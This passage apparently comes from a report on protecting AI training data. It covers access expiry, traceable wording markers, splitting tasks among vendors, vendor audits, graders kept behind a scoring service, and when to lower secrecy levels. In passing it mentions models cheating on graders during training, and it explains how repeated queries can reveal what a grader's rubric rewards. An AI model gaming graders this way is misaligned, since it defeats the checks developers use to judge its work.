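| Splitting work among vendors | Restricted | Shared vendors | More coordination and less consistent work |
| Traceable markers | Restricted | Contractors and vendors | Many versions of one document to maintain |
| Export limits | Sealed | Intruders and departing staff | No work on local copies |
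| Graders run as a service | Sealed | Vendors, contractors and outside hosts | Faults in graders become harder to find |

**Access and export.** Granting access by project only works if the access ends with the project. The simplest method is to give every permission an expiry date, perhaps 90 days away, so that someone has to ask for an extension. This limits what departing staff can copy in their last weeks, but it doesn't affect what they remember.

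Small Sealed files, such as a data recipe, need more than a limit on outgoing traffic. Researchers can open them on a remote machine that sends only a picture of the screen, with copying, printing and downloads turned off. An employee could still photograph the screen, but an intruder with a stolen password would take longer to steal the contents. Researchers could no longer work offline or paste a rubric into their usual tools.

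Developers should also keep sealed text away from outside companies that host models, given the leaks Dragos found. They can use their own models for judging and rewriting instead, though this takes processors away from other work.

**Traceable markers** can show whose copy leaked, though they don't prevent leaks. Suppose the developer finds places in its annotation instructions where two wordings mean the same thing, such as "choose the shorter answer" and "prefer the briefer answer". With *k* such places, it can make 2ᵏ versions. To give each of 6,400 annotators a unique copy, it needs 13 places, because 2¹² is 4,096 and 2¹³ is 8,192.

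A leaked extract that contains only five of the 13 markers narrows the search to about 6,400 ÷ 2⁵ = 200 people. Two annotators who compare their copies will see where the copies differ, and a language model can erase every marker by rewording the document. This control works best against people who forward files carelessly. Annotators should know about it, because it cannot deter them otherwise.

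**Splitting work among vendors.** A developer that uses more vendors exposes its full instructions in more places, but it can reduce this exposure by giving each vendor only part of a task. One vendor could build a simulated accounting system, another could write the prompts, and the developer's own staff could write the graders. A thief who broke into either vendor would then get only part of the environment.

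This arrangement can delay repairs. People who make good tasks fix the prompt, the environment and the grader together as they watch models cheat. When three groups divide this work, a fault that no group is responsible for may go unfixed for weeks. A developer should probably save this control for its most valuable tasks.

**Vendor audits.** Sherman recommends that organisations "Know Your Supplier", which means checking that every company providing their data has adequate security. Public cases suggest that an audit of a data vendor should look for documents exposed through public links, customers' files protected by the same password, software that automatically updates to unchecked versions, and subcontractors with no written duty of confidentiality. A simple search for public links would have found Scale AI's exposed instructions. An audit would have helped with the Mercor breach only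 if it had covered the software Mercor depended on.

Small startups that build reinforcement-learning environments can't answer a long questionnaire from every customer. If several developers accepted one shared audit, each vendor would go through it only once. The developers would have to agree on what the audit covers without telling one another what they buy.

**Graders as a service.** Developers usually distribute a grader with its task, so everyone who runs the task has a copy. The developer can instead keep the grader on one protected system. The training software sends in a finished attempt and gets back a score, and only the small team that maintains the grader sees the tests.

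The delay would be minor. Suppose each score takes two extra seconds. For a run like Beam's, with 100 million attempts and 110,000 under way at once, the added time is about

(100 × 10⁶ × 2) ÷ 110,000 ≈ 1,800 seconds,

or half an hour in a four-week run. Researchers would lose more time on faults like the one in Mercor's grader, which are hard to diagnose from scores alone. The maintainers therefore need to investigate complaints quickly.

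A scoring service also reveals a little about its rubric with every score. If a rubric has ten criteria and the service returns the fraction met, a user can delete one paragraph from a report and see whether the score falls by a tenth. A few dozen such tests could reveal most of what the rubric rewards. The developer can limit attempts per task, but training may need 64 or more, so the limit can't be very low. An all-or-nothing score reveals less but makes some tasks much harder to learn from.

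Vendors could offer the same service to their customers without handing over a grader. The vendor would then receive every attempt by the customer's unreleased model, which is more sensitive than most graders. A frontier developer should accept that arrangement only if the service runs on the developer's own machines and sends nothing back to the vendor.

### Is the money better spent on weights?

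A thief can use stolen weights sooner than stolen data, and money spent on protecting graders can't be spent on protecting weights. For a developer whose weights are badly protected, these are good reasons to secure the weights first. Suppose theft of the weights would cost the developer $1 billion and has a 10% chance of happening each year. If $2 million of extra security halved that chance, it would prevent an expected loss of $50 million a year.

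Further spending on protecting the same asset usually reduces risk by less. If the yearly chance of the weights being stolen is already down to 1%, another $2 million might reduce it to 0.9%, which is worth $1 million a year. The same $2 million spent on vendor audits and a grader service might cut the yearly chance of losing $30 million worth of graders and instructions from 20% to 10%, which is worth $3 million. These figures are invented, but they show why the best use of the money depends on how much the developer has already done. They also leave out harm to the public. If the weights could help someone build a weapon, protecting them should come first, even when protecting data would save the developer more money.

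The defences around the weights also leave much of the data unprotected. A shielded server room doesn't protect instructions on a vendor's shared drive or recordings of an annotator's job interview. Sherman warns that policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time, training data around 2017 and weights more recently, and neglect the rest. Companies can make the same mistake when they set their security budgets.

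### Does secrecy slow research too much?

Researchers work faster when they can see what their colleagues have tried, and failures are the easiest results to lose. A team that can't see which filters its colleagues have rejected, for example, might test them all again. A developer that Seals its experiments could repeat the same failed tests several times and fall behind a rival that shares results freely among its own staff.

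The developer can reduce repeated work by keeping exact settings Sealed and letting everyone who works on data read a short verdict, such as "removing short lines did not help". A list of these verdicts would be useful to a thief, so it should be Restricted. With this compromise, the developer accepts a somewhat higher risk of theft.

It also helps to measure how much work happens under the strictest rules. The developer could set a limit, for example that no more than a tenth of its researchers need Sealed files in a normal week. If more do, managers would have to divide an asset into smaller parts, lower its level, or explain to the head of research why they can't. A small company that depends on moving quickly might reasonably choose a lower limit and accept more leaks. It can't make that choice for user conversations, because the users would bear much of the harm.

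### Review dates

A level that nobody reviews will stay high, because an employee who lowers it takes the blame for a leak and gets no credit for the time saved. The developer can remove this incentive by lowering the level automatically. When an asset's shelf life ends, its score for rival gain drops by one point unless the owner gives a written reason to keep it. For example, preference data from January would become Internal in July without a meeting. The scores for harm, legal duty and danger should never drop automatically.

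User conversations stay Sealed until the developer deletes them, so their review date is the deletion date, unless a court has ordered the developer to keep them. For licensed content, the review date is the day the licence ends.

Some events should trigger an earlier review:

- An open dataset of similar quality appears.
- A vendor sells the same tasks to another developer.
- The developer's own model solves most of the tasks.
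- Someone leaks part of the asset.

A leak doesn't always justify lowering an asset's level. If one thief has a copy of a file, the developer can still keep the file from everyone else. If the whole file is on a public website, the score for rival gain should drop to 0, but the people named in the file may still need protection from further copying.

A collection can also become more dangerous over time. A set of hacking tasks that was far too hard for last year's open models might be at the right level to train this year's. The developer should therefore recheck its dangerous collections whenever a much stronger open model appears, even if the files haven't changed.
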